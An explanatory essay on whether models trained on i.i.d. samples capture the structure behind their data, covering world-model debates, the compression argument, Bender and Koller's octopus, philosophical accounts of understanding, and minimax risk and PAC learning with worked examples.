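# Whether a model trained on i.i.d. samples understands the structure behind its data, and the minimax definition of success

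## What is being asked when we ask whether a model understands its data?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. The examples come from some source, such as people writing sentences, planets moving around a star, or a program playing legal moves in a board game. A good model then predicts further examples from the same source, often very accurately. The structure of the source is the rule or mechanism that determines what it can produce. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a model that predicts well has captured this structure or has only learned regularities that correlate with it and predict nearly as well. They also disagree about whether success should mean predicting well on average or, on a minimax definition, achieving the best possible guarantee for the worst case.

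In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like the ones it had learned from, but its developers noticed that it was more likely to answer "malignant" when a ruler appeared in the picture, because malignant lesions in their data were more often photographed with one. Few people would say this network understood skin cancer. Large language models are a harder case. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, language processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

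The dispute is partly about what "understanding" means. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that the two camps talk past each other because they rarely define it. One camp infers from models' successes that they have some understanding, while the other infers from their elementary failures that they have none. Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree. A system that has only memorised its training data has none, and a system with a compact internal model that supports predictions under a wide range of conditions has a lot. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, would rather drop the word and ask a question that an experiment can settle. Andreas (2025), in *Language Models as World Models?*, also treats the dispute as partly, but not entirely, terminological. Discussing the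 rest of it requires a few terms and a small example.

### Training on samples

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible example. Samples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when they all come from the same distribution and none influences another. Rolls of a single die are i.i.d., but a city's daily temperatures are not, because warm days tend to follow warm days.

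A loss is a number that scores one prediction against what happened, with higher numbers being worse. The choice of loss depends on what the user cares about. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a fire alarm, in which a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, while a false alarm costs the 2,000 kroner of calling out the fire brigade. A model's risk is its expected loss, which is its average loss over all possible examples, weighted by their probability.

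We can't compute the risk directly when the distribution is unknown, but we can compute the average loss on the samples. Training therefore adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until that average is small. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, explain why this tends to work. If the model is fixed in advance and the loss is well behaved, the average over n independent samples is almost always within about 1/√n of the risk, so a hundred times as much data shrinks the gap roughly tenfold. They stress that such guarantees concern average performance on data distributed much like the training data.

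The words "fixed in advance" matter because training picks a model that fits these particular samples, so its average loss on them tends to understate its risk. Seldin's extreme case is the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies its answer from the most similar training example. Every training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the rule has zero loss on the training data however badly it does on new data. The usual remedy is to hold some samples back for testing. The average loss on these samples is an unbiased estimate of the risk, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average. As Seldin points out, this stops being true once anyone uses the samples to choose between models, even if they are still called a test set.

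The word "model" can mean either a learner, which is a procedure that takes in a data set and returns a function, or a trained model, which is the function it returns. The nearest-neighbour method, for example, is a learner, and it returns a different trained model when given last year's patients instead of this year's. Some measures apply to only one of the two. Minimax risk, for instance, is the smallest worst-case risk that any *learner* can achieve over a class of possible structures. The same large network can be both a trained model and a learner. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) treats a foundation model (a network trained broadly so that people can later adapt it to other tasks) as a learner, since a user can give it a small new data set and get a new function back.

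Language models follow the same scheme, with a sequence as each example. The model reads the sequence from left to right and, at each position, gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The usual loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the loss on a whole sequence as the sum of these losses. Next-token prediction remains the typical way to train large language models, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers increasingly refine models for specific tasks afterwards.

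### A walker on a line

Vafa and colleagues use a simple data source. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of positions, numbered 1 to 5 in this example. At each step it moves left, stays, or moves right, choosing among its legal moves with equal probability. The only illegal moves are left from position 1 and right from position 5. Each sample is a sequence of a hundred moves, without the positions. The sequences are independent of each other, but the moves within a sequence are not, because each move affects which moves can follow.

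Here is how one sequence might begin:

| Step | Position (hidden) | Legal moves | Move made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | stay, right | right |
| 2 | 2 | left, stay, right | right |
| 3 | 3 | left, stay, right | stay |
| 4 | 3 | left, stay, right | left |
| 5 | 2 | left, stay, right | right |
| 6 | 3 | left, stay, right | right |
| 7 | 4 | left, stay, right | right |
| 8 | 5 | left, stay | |

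The model receives only the last column, but the position can be recovered from it as 1 plus the number of rights so far minus the number of lefts. After seven moves that gives 1 + 5 − 1 = 5, so the eighth move cannot be a right. Suppose a second walker opens with right, right, right. These match the first walker's last three moves, but the second walker is at position 4, where another right is legal. The position therefore determines which moves are possible next, while the most recent moves alone do not always do so.

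### Predicting without the position

Critics often say that language models learn only "surface statistics". *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes these as a long list of correlations that do not reflect a causal model of the process behind the data. For text, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of counting how often "dog" rather than "cat" follows "The best pet is a". For the walker, surface statistics are the frequencies of short runs of moves. Over a long walk, three rights in a row leave the walker at position 4 as often as at position 5. The chance of a fourth right is one in three at position 4 and zero at position 5, so a fourth right follows one time in six overall. A table of run frequencies would give a chance of one in six at both positions, which is wrong at each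 but not far off.

How much worse the compromise performs depends on the loss. If the loss counts wrong guesses, knowing the position does not reduce it. Staying is legal everywhere and always at least as likely as any other legal move, so a program that outputs "stay" at every step achieves the highest possible accuracy, about 38 percent, and never makes an illegal guess.

The logarithmic loss used for language models is more demanding, because it scores the probabilities and not just the top guess. Measured in bits, the loss is one when the predictor gives probability one half to the move that occurs. Over a long walk, a predictor that tracks the position has an average loss of about 1.40 bits per move, and one that ignores the history and always reports the overall frequencies of the three moves has an average loss of about 1.58. Predictors that use longer runs of recent moves close this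 gap. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves a more general result. If the past of a sequence carries at most I bits of information about its future, then the best predictor that looks only at the last ℓ observations falls short of the best predictor of all by at most I/ℓ bits per step, on average. The reasoning is that a surprising observation reveals something about the hidden past, which improves later predictions. The amount left to reveal is limited, so these surprises eventually run out.

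The walker's past affects its future only through its position, which takes five values, so the mutual information I between past and future is at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A predictor that uses only the last fifty moves can therefore come within 0.05 bits per move of one that knows the position exactly. Building a table of predictions for every run of fifty moves would be impractical, because the data needed grow exponentially with the length of the run. But low average loss doesn't require a predictor to track the walker's position.

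The remaining errors occur after unusual runs of moves. After ten stays in a row, the walker is very probably at one end of the line, because staying is likelier there, but those ten moves don't show which end. A table of ten-move runs will therefore put the chances of left and right at about a quarter each, although one of them is almost certainly impossible. Such runs come before only about three moves in ten thousand, so these errors barely affect the average. For this reason, Sharan and colleagues interpret their theorem as a partly negative result, since average error may be the wrong thing to measure where long-range dependencies matter.

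### Three things a model might have learned

"The model has learned the walker" can mean at least three things, and they come apart.

It can mean that the model accurately predicts further sequences. This is what training aims at, and held-out sequences test it directly.

Understanding can mean that the model encodes the walker's position in its internal activity, where someone inspecting the model can read it. Accurate prediction does not guarantee this. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a lookup table could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. They require that a simple function, such as a weighted sum, recover the state of the world from the network's internal activity, and that no equally simple function recover it from the raw input. The second condition matters for the walker because its position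 is already a weighted sum of the input, with +1 for each right and −1 for each left. A weighted sum may therefore recover the position from a network's internal activity even if training contributed nothing.

Or it can mean that the model can use the position to answer questions it was not trained to answer, such as whether the walker is nearer the left end or the right, how many steps it is from position 5, or where the walker in the table would be now if its third move had been a left instead of a stay (position 4). A table of run frequencies does not contain the answers. A network that encodes the position may not be able to answer them either, because it may compute its output from a different part of its internal activity. Mitchell reports a spectrum of models, proposed by Andreas, ordered by the questions they can help to answer: a lookup table, a map, an orrery (a clockwork model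 of the planets), and a full simulator, which can also handle "what if" questions. Of the three abilities, this one is closest to what philosophers usually mean by understanding, which Beckmann and Queloz describe as a grasp of how things connect that lets whoever has it cope with new circumstances and counterfactual cases.

Testing a model on held-out sequences cannot show whether it encodes the structure behind its data or uses that encoding. The test measures only how well the model predicts what comes next, so two models that output the same probabilities on every sequence get the same score, even if they work differently inside. To find an encoding, a researcher has to examine the network's internal activity. Finding out whether the network uses it requires altering that activity and observing the output, or setting a new task. A new task usually requires further training, if only on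 a few labelled examples. The result then shows what function the network learns from the new data, which may differ from anything the original model computed.

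## Does predicting samples well require learning what produced them?

A held-out test measures only prediction. But if no model could predict well enough without learning what produced the samples, a good score would be evidence that the model had learned it. Many AI researchers believe this about text. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who calls text "a projection of the world". He thinks that a network trained to predict the next word learns a compressed, usable representation of that world. Others think that no amount of text could teach a model what the text means. In October 2026, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the field as deeply divided.

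### The compression argument

The usual case for Sutskever's view goes through data compression, which means storing data in as few bits as possible:

1. Predicting text and compressing it are the same task.
2. The best possible compression exploits every regularity in the text, and many of these regularities come from the things the text is about.
3. Therefore, a model that predicts text well enough must have captured those things.

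Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. If a predictor gives probability p to the next token, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so the total loss is roughly the length of the compressed file. Storing a hundred of the walker's moves takes about 158 bits with a predictor that ignores the history and about 140 bits with one that tracks the position. Many regularities in text also almost certainly come from outside the text. If a book contains many lines like "4,817 × 362 =", each followed by the right seven digits, predicting those digits requires multiplication.

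A model can predict samples well without capturing all the structure behind them. The best predictor of the walker tracks its position, but by the theorem of Sharan and colleagues, a predictor that sees only the last fifty moves does almost as well. The compression argument therefore shows only what a perfect predictor must capture. Real models are imperfect, and we can't tell from their loss which regularities they have missed.

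The ordinary training loss is also an incomplete measure of compression. Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* uses minimum description length, which adds the length of a general hypothesis about the data to the length of the data when encoded using that hypothesis. The training loss counts only the second length, so a network with billions of parameters can lower it by storing passages or accumulating special cases, without finding a compact rule.

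Training does sometimes find the compact rule anyway. Beckmann and Queloz discuss "grokking", in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training data abruptly starts to do well on unseen data, typically while its internal complexity falls. But they also cite evidence that language models memorise some text word for word and exploit shallow correlations, so the compression argument probably describes only part of what a model learns.

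Beckmann and Queloz look at what a model's internal variable does to judge whether it is about something in the world. They are answering a sceptic who says that any efficient compressor has internal variables that correlate with the true ones, and that correlation alone doesn't make a variable about anything. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they set this pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it claimed to be the bridge. The pattern evidently helps produce what the model writes about the bridge, which a mere correlate would not do.

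### The transitivity argument

A shorter argument from online discussions does not rely on compression. A language model models text, and text models the world, since "Paris is in France" is a much more common sentence than "Paris is in Spain". If modelling is transitive, the language model models the world.

But modelling isn't transitive in general. Suppose a daily bulletin gives the temperature and then names a sponsor. A program that predicts only the sponsors models the bulletin, and the bulletin models the weather, but the program contains no information about the weather. A language model that had mastered only spelling and grammar would be in the same position. We can safely infer that a model of text also models the world only if it captures the parts of the text that depend on the world, which the compression argument was supposed to establish.

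Text is also a distorted record of the world. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, note that word frequencies may not match the frequencies of things. They give the example of four-legged dogs, which writers rarely describe as four-legged because nearly all dogs are.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller are better known for arguing that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between forms and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to convey about something outside language. In their account, understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it.

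In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and message each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but over time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often replied to similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give a useful answer.

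The reasoning behind the story is that meaning relates forms to something else, the octopus has observed only forms, and nobody can learn a relation by observing only one side of it. More text doesn't help because it only provides more forms. Bender and Koller also argue that a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, but has never seen what any program does with its inputs, has no way to learn how to run one.

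The story also makes a prediction about behaviour that now looks wrong. When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it continued with "You're not going to get away with this!" Language models in late 2026 give sensible advice about bears and catapults, and they write and debug substantial programs. Bender and Koller expected failure partly because people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But a model that has found compact rules doesn't need to memorise every reply, just as someone who can multiply doesn't need an infinite multiplication table.

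Today's models do not refute the argument about meaning, because developers no longer train the leading ones on text alone. They also use images, people's ratings of answers and the results of running code, and Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from data that go beyond form. The two also grant that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java from code alone, using the unit tests it contains, which are short checks of what a program should return for a given input, if its developers had equipped it to recognise them.

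### Learning meaning from assertions

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) studies this concession mathematically. Programmers usually write assertions that will pass, so `x = 3; assert x == 3` contains a fact about what the code means. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" does something similar in English. The question is how much meaning a learner could recover from assertions like these.

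In this model, a language gives each expression e a value ⟦e | κ⟧ in each context κ, where the context is the text before and after the expression. In arithmetic, for example, ⟦2+6 | κ⟧ is 8. The learner may ask an oracle, any number of times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. This gives the learner much more help than reading would, since it chooses its questions and the oracle is never wrong.

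The learner is a program μ that turns each expression into a representation, μ(e), without knowing in which context the expression will appear. A second program, δ, cannot consult the oracle. It receives two representations and a context, and decides whether the expressions have the same value there. Merrill and colleagues say that the pair *emulates* a class of languages if, for every language in the class and every context in which both expressions are valid,

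⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) answers yes.

Emulation is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, a condition the paper calls strong transparency. Given an expression e, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, querying the oracle until it finds one that equals e, and returns that string's position in the order. The search always ends because e is itself one of the strings. In arithmetic, "2+6", "4+4" and "8" all get the position of "8", so δ only has to check whether two numbers are equal.

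Variables violate strong transparency, because x can be 3 in one program and 7 in another. Merrill and colleagues construct a class of languages without strong transparency in which emulation fails. Each language consists of short Python programs that mention a constant M, which may be infinite and whose value the learner doesn't know. Each program contains a number n and a function `leq()` that returns whether n < M. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` so that δ can compute whether they have the same value.

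If M is infinite, they always do, so the learner gets the answer "same" for every n it tries. It must eventually stop and produce its representations, say after trying values of n up to 1,000. If M were 1,001 instead, the oracle would have given the same answers and the learner would have produced the same representations. But the two languages disagree for every n above 1,000, so δ must be wrong about one of them. The same problem arises wherever the learner stops, because some finite M is larger than every n it tried.

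This failure depends on how strict the definition is. The same pair of programs must work for every possible M, without a single mistake in any context. The task is easy if M is known. Merrill and colleagues also note that if the programs contain only numbers up to some fixed limit, a binary search finds M with few questions. A learner that wrongly concluded that M is infinite would err only on numbers larger than any it had tried, and such numbers might be rare in practice.

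The learner fails because finitely many observations fit more than one language, a difficulty that affects learning from samples generally. A learner with a camera would face the same problem unless the camera revealed M, so the result also has little to do with lacking a body or eyes.

Where the learner succeeds, it still does less than Bender and Koller ask for. It can sort expressions by whether they have the same value, but this doesn't tell it what any of them refers to. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is reference to things in the world, an ungrounded system lacks it by definition. Their proofs don't cover natural languages, though they expect a similar limit there.

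### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave sceptics their slogan by describing a language model as stitching together linguistic forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". The paper attributes any coherence in the output to readers, who are used to treating sentences as somebody's attempt to communicate.

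Mitchell and Krakauer's survey *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) describes how the language model BERT did almost as well as people at choosing which of two statements was consistent with an argument. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" often gave the answer away. When they changed the data to remove these cues, BERT did no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer worry that much larger models can exploit correlations too subtle for anyone to notice, so a test that measures understanding in people may not measure it in machines.

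An early reply was that such lapses might be temporary. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, found it far from obvious that such models could ever understand language, but knew of no definitive reason they could not. More recently, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) restated the slogan as a hypothesis that experiments can count against, namely that word co-occurrence, syntactic patterns and similar surface regularities can explain everything a model does. The paper tests models on tasks resembling invented languages and argues that some use of meaning explains the correct answers much better. Such evidence is never quite conclusive, because a defender can always propose a subtler surface pattern, but each new pattern makes the hypothesis less attractive.

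*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) objects that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, gain information from their own output, while parrots do not. The paper still accepts one part of the slogan, that even advanced models are not bound to the truth.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) addresses communicative intent, which neither of these replies does. It separates semantic meaning, which words have in a language, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends by them. A nurse can be right about what a doctor's instructions mean even if the doctor had something else in mind. A chatbot's sentences can therefore be meaningful without an intention behind them. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot understands them, since a printed train timetable is also meaningful and understands nothing.

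### What philosophers require of understanding

Philosophers of science have long discussed understanding, mostly with people in mind. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) recounts that Carl Hempel, a leading theorist of explanation, dismissed understanding as a psychological by-product of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) reports Henk de Regt's reply that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. If so, a model doesn't need that feeling to understand the structure behind its data.

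Many accounts of understanding begin with dependence. In *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, Grimm holds that understanding why something happened rather than something else means grasping what the difference depends on. For example, the walker cannot go right at step 8 because it has reached the end of the line. Someone who grasps this can also anticipate what would happen if things were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Grimm compares this kind of knowledge to a "mobile" map, whose parts shift as its variables change. To understand the walk in this sense, a trained model would need to answer what-if questions, such as whether the walker could have gone right if the line had had six positions. The walker could have, but nothing in the model's training on a five-position line requires it to have an answer.

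MIT's article about experiments by Vafa and colleagues, *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), uses Kepler and Newton to illustrate the difference between predicting samples well and learning what produced them. Kepler's laws accurately predicted the planets' positions. Newton's laws did too, but they also applied to cannonballs and tides because they describe what the motion depends on.

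Alison Hills holds that understanding requires what she calls cognitive control. Someone who accepts another person's explanation must also be able to use the relationship it describes to draw conclusions and explain similar cases. This is hard to test in language models because their training data contains so many explanations. A fair test would need a case that the training data doesn't explain.

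According to *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), De Regt's own criterion is that scientists understand a theory if they can reason qualitatively about its consequences without exact calculation. A model that met this criterion could work out, without simulating any walks, that the walker runs into an end less often on a longer line.

Wilkenfeld instead argues that understanding is a kind of compression. One person understands something better than another to the extent that she can produce more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. He recalls a fellow student who memorised a whole proof for a logic exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step, whereas an experienced logician remembers a few main points and reconstructs the rest. For the walker, the compact representation is the current position, the two ends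 and the rule for moving. A table of fifty-move runs could yield nearly the same predictions, but it would be vastly larger and useless for most other questions.

Wilkenfeld counts only compressions that would help a person reconstruct the information, so his view supports the compression argument less than it seems to. He says that a computer might store a proof as a pattern of symbols without understanding it. It is unclear how he would classify a compact representation that works well for a network but that no human would use.

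Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding can come from luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Kvanvig thinks that someone can come to understand history from a book full of errors if their dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Duncan Pritchard thinks that the correct picture must come from a reliable source or method. A similar question arises when a network finds the right rule only because its inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to choose when the data leave several open, happened to suit the source of its data. Its answers would be just as good, but Pritchard would presumably want to know whether the same method works on other data sources.

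Several of these accounts treat explaining as a sign of understanding, and language models now explain fluently. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) warns that a system could produce compelling explanations without the competence that normally accompanies them. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that it would be unfair to demand that a model report its internal computations, because people explain their answers by giving reasons and don't report what their neurons did. Both points seem correct. An explanation is good evidence of understanding when the model's other answers agree with it. For example, a model that says the walker was at the end of the line should also be able to say how many steps the walker would need to get back to the start.

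Beckmann and Queloz draw on this literature to distinguish three kinds of understanding in language models. Conceptual understanding means connecting different appearances of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding means keeping track of facts as they change, and principled understanding means replacing memorised facts with a rule that connects them. For the walker, these would roughly be recognising that different histories lead to the same position, knowing the current position, and having the rule that updates it. They think it is a mistake to ask whether language models as a class understand, because one network can use good rules for some tasks and crude shortcuts for others.

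### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on what a model outputs for every possible input and how it computes those outputs. Bender and Koller, for example, discuss translation systems trained only on separate texts in two languages. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, the conclusion might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. No level of performance would then count against their view of what such a system understands, because that view follows from their definition of meaning.

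*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the parrot argument works only if meaning depends on intentions and on things outside language. On other theories, a word's meaning is its relations to other words, which a model can learn from text. People who hold different theories could agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it knows what "coconut" means. Mitchell and Krakauer mention the view that understanding the word "tickle" means connecting it to a sensation. On that view, a model with no sensations doesn't understand the word, however well it writes about tickling.

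Other disagreements would disappear. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether language models form anything like human concepts, and whether enormous systems of correlations could serve the same purpose without them. Both are questions of fact, but if correlations were enough, people could still argue about whether to call the result understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest it might be a new, nonhuman kind of understanding.

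They also wrote in 2022 that language models had shown only limited signs of the abilities that concepts give people, such as reasoning about hypothetical cases, testing hypotheses and explaining things. Current models routinely do all of these. The factual dispute is now mostly about how reliably they do so in unfamiliar situations, and average loss is weak evidence of that. The octopus ran out of useful replies only when something unusual happened, and the learner in Merrill and colleagues' proof fails only on numbers beyond those it has tried.

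## What does a minimax definition of success say?

In Merrill and colleagues' proof, a single learner has to succeed for every possible value of M, including the one on which it does worst. Statisticians have judged methods by similar standards since 1939, when Abraham Wald proposed choosing the method whose largest risk is smallest. The International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' entry *Abraham Wald* (2008) also credits him as the first to formally treat estimation and hypothesis testing as one problem, making a decision under uncertainty.

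### Minimax risk

In Wald's framework, the loss depends on the decision and on the distribution that produced the data. The decision can be a number, a choice between hypotheses or a trained model. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one, and Wald (1949) wanted his theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* to cover it.

Let P stand for a structure together with the distribution of samples it produces, and let S be n independent samples from P. A learner A turns S into a trained model A(S), and L(A(S), P) is the loss of that model if P is the true structure. The minimax risk, in the form that Oechtering, in *Infotheory for Statistics and Learning*, gives for i.i.d. samples, is then

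minimax risk = inf_A sup_P E[L(A(S), P)]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. E is the average over all the sets of n samples that P might produce. The supremum, sup, is the largest value of this average over all the structures in the class. The infimum, inf, is the smallest that any learner can make this largest value. (Supremum and infimum are a maximum and a minimum, except that they also cover values that can be approached but not reached.)

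Read from left to right, the formula gives the order of choices in a game. Someone picks a learner, knowing the class but not the true structure. An opponent who knows the learner then picks the structure that is worst for it. Finally, the samples are drawn at random. Wald connected his theory to zero-sum games, in which one player loses exactly what the other wins. The opponent represents the requirement that the guarantee hold for every structure in the class, so the definition doesn't assume that nature is hostile.

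The learner has to be chosen before the opponent picks a structure, because a learner chosen afterwards could be made to return the right answer without looking at any data. The opponent picks the structure before the samples are drawn, so it can't choose unlucky samples. Minimax risk is therefore the worst case, over structures, of the average loss over samples.

### A biased coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to estimate θ, its probability of heads. The class contains every θ from 0 to 1, and the loss is the squared difference between the estimate and θ. The obvious learner returns the sample frequency, X/100, where X is the number of heads. Its risk is θ(1−θ)/100, which reaches its maximum of 0.0025 when the coin is fair.

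*Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) derives the learner with the smallest worst-case risk for estimating a coin's probability of heads. After X heads in n tosses, this learner's estimate is (X + √n/2)/(n + √n). With 100 tosses, this is (X + 5)/110, the frequency of heads after adding five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails. If ten of the 100 tosses are heads, the estimate is 0.136 instead of the observed frequency of 0.1.

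Its risk has two parts. One is the variance, which comes from the luck of the tosses, and the other is the square of the systematic error that the imaginary tosses introduce:

- variance = 100θ(1−θ)/110²
- squared systematic error = (5 − 10θ)²/110² = (25 − 100θ(1−θ))/110²

When we add them, the terms containing θ cancel. The risk is 25/110² = 1/484, or about 0.00207, for every possible coin.

No learner has a lower worst risk than (X + 5)/110. To prove this, Hoff lets the opponent draw θ at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred on one half. Against this distribution, (X + 5)/110 has the lowest average risk of any learner, and that average is 1/484 because its risk is 1/484 for every θ. Any other learner's average risk is therefore at least 1/484, and so is its worst risk, because a learner's worst risk can't be lower than its average.

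| Probability of heads | Risk of X/100 | Risk of (X + 5)/110 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |
| 0.3 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
| 0.5 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |

The minimax learner has a lower worst-case risk than the sample frequency, but a higher risk at many probabilities of heads. At a probability of 0.1, its risk is more than twice as high, and it has the lower risk only for probabilities between about 0.29 and 0.71. With 10,000 tosses, its worst-case risk is only 2 percent lower, and it has the lower risk only between about 0.43 and 0.57. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax statistical procedure* warns that the minimax principle does not always lead to a reasonable conclusion.

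Which learner is minimax depends on the loss as well as the class, so calling a learner minimax means very little unless we name both. For example, if we divide the squared error by θ(1−θ), so that errors about very lopsided coins count for more, the sample frequency becomes the minimax learner.

Risk is sometimes the wrong thing to compare. Suppose the task is to guess the next toss of a coin, and the loss counts wrong guesses. Every learner is wrong half the time about a fair coin, so the minimax risk is one half. But a learner that ignores the data and guesses at random is wrong half the time about every coin, so it also achieves the minimax risk. Comparing regret instead solves this problem. Regret is the learner's error rate minus that of the best possible guesser for the same coin. On a two-headed coin, the random guesser falls short of the best by 50 percentage points. A learner that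 guesses whichever side came up more often in 100 tosses falls short by at most about 2 points on average, whatever the coin. *Crash course on learning theory, part 1* (2015) defines the basic goal of statistical learning as minimising the largest such shortfall, measured against the best function in a chosen set.

### Probably approximately correct

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) applied a guarantee of this kind to computers that learn rules. The learner sees inputs drawn from an unknown distribution and labeled by an unknown rule. It must return a rule that, with high probability, makes few errors on new inputs from the same distribution. Researchers now call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

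In the definition given by Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, someone chooses an acceptable error rate ε and an acceptable probability of failure δ. A learner PAC-learns a class of rules if, for any such choice, there is a sample size beyond which

sup_P Pr(error rate of A(S) > ε) < δ

where P now consists of a rule in the class and any distribution of inputs. This is a minimax statement with a particular loss. Let the loss be 1 if the trained model's error rate exceeds ε, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is then the probability of failure, and PAC learning requires the worst case of that to be below δ. PAC learning accepts any learner that meets the target, even if another learner would do better. Valiant also required the learner to finish in a reasonable time, which Wald's definition does not.

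When the class of rules is finite, a learner can guarantee success without knowing the true rule or the distribution. Suppose the class contains 1,000 rules, including the true one, and the learner returns any rule that fits all the samples. A rule that is wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs fits a random sample with probability less than 0.99, so it fits n samples with probability less than 0.99ⁿ. The probability that any such rule fits them all is less than 1,000 × 0.99ⁿ, which is below 1 percent once n reaches 1,146. The calculation doesn't depend on which rule is true or how the inputs are distributed, so it covers the worst case. The number of samples needed grows slowly with the size of the class, reaching 1,833 for a million rules.

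The guarantee covers the worst distribution of inputs, but it assumes that the training and test inputs come from the same distribution. György and colleagues explain that the guarantee can be so general because inputs too rare to appear in training are also too rare to matter much in the test. For large neural networks, however, standard calculations of this type often give bounds too loose to be informative. Jeon and Van Roy (2024) use this problem to motivate a Bayesian alternative in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*.

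### Two rules that 512 samples often fail to separate

A lower bound on minimax risk shows that no learner can do better in the worst case. György and colleagues obtain one from just two rules. In a small version of their example, each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, with all pairs equally likely. One rule labels a pair 1 if the first number is at least as large as the second, and the other does so only if the first number is larger. The rules disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which happens for one pair in 1,024.

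Suppose that a learner gets 512 labelled pairs and has to return the right rule. The probability that none of the pairs contains equal numbers is

(1 − 1/1024)⁵¹² ≈ 0.61

In that case the labels are the same under both rules, so the learner receives the same data and returns the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of the rules. Its probabilities of failing under the two rules must therefore add up to at least 0.61, so at least one of them must be 0.30 or more.

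A learner that always returns "at least as large" when in doubt never fails if that rule is true, but fails 61 percent of the time if the other rule is true. A learner that tosses a coin when in doubt fails about 30 percent of the time under either rule, which is the minimax risk. Getting the minimax risk below 1 percent would take about 4,000 samples.

György and colleagues prove more generally that if two rules in a class disagree on a fraction p of inputs, then for every learner given fewer than 1/(2p) samples, there is a rule in the class on which it fails with probability at least one quarter. A bigger network or a better training algorithm would not help unless it used information from outside the samples.

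The result is much less alarming if the loss is the error rate. Returning the wrong rule causes at most one error in 1,024 inputs, so the learner that tosses a coin when in doubt has an expected error rate of only about 0.0003. With the same data, this learner is bad at naming the rule but almost perfect at predicting labels. Someone who proposes a minimax definition of understanding therefore has to choose which of these counts as success, and that choice can't be derived from the mathematics.

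### Why the class matters

If the class contains only one structure, success is trivial. György and colleagues mention a learner that returns "at least as large" whatever the data. If that is the only rule in the class, the learner has zero minimax risk even though it has learned nothing. A program with the five-position walker written into it would succeed in the same way.

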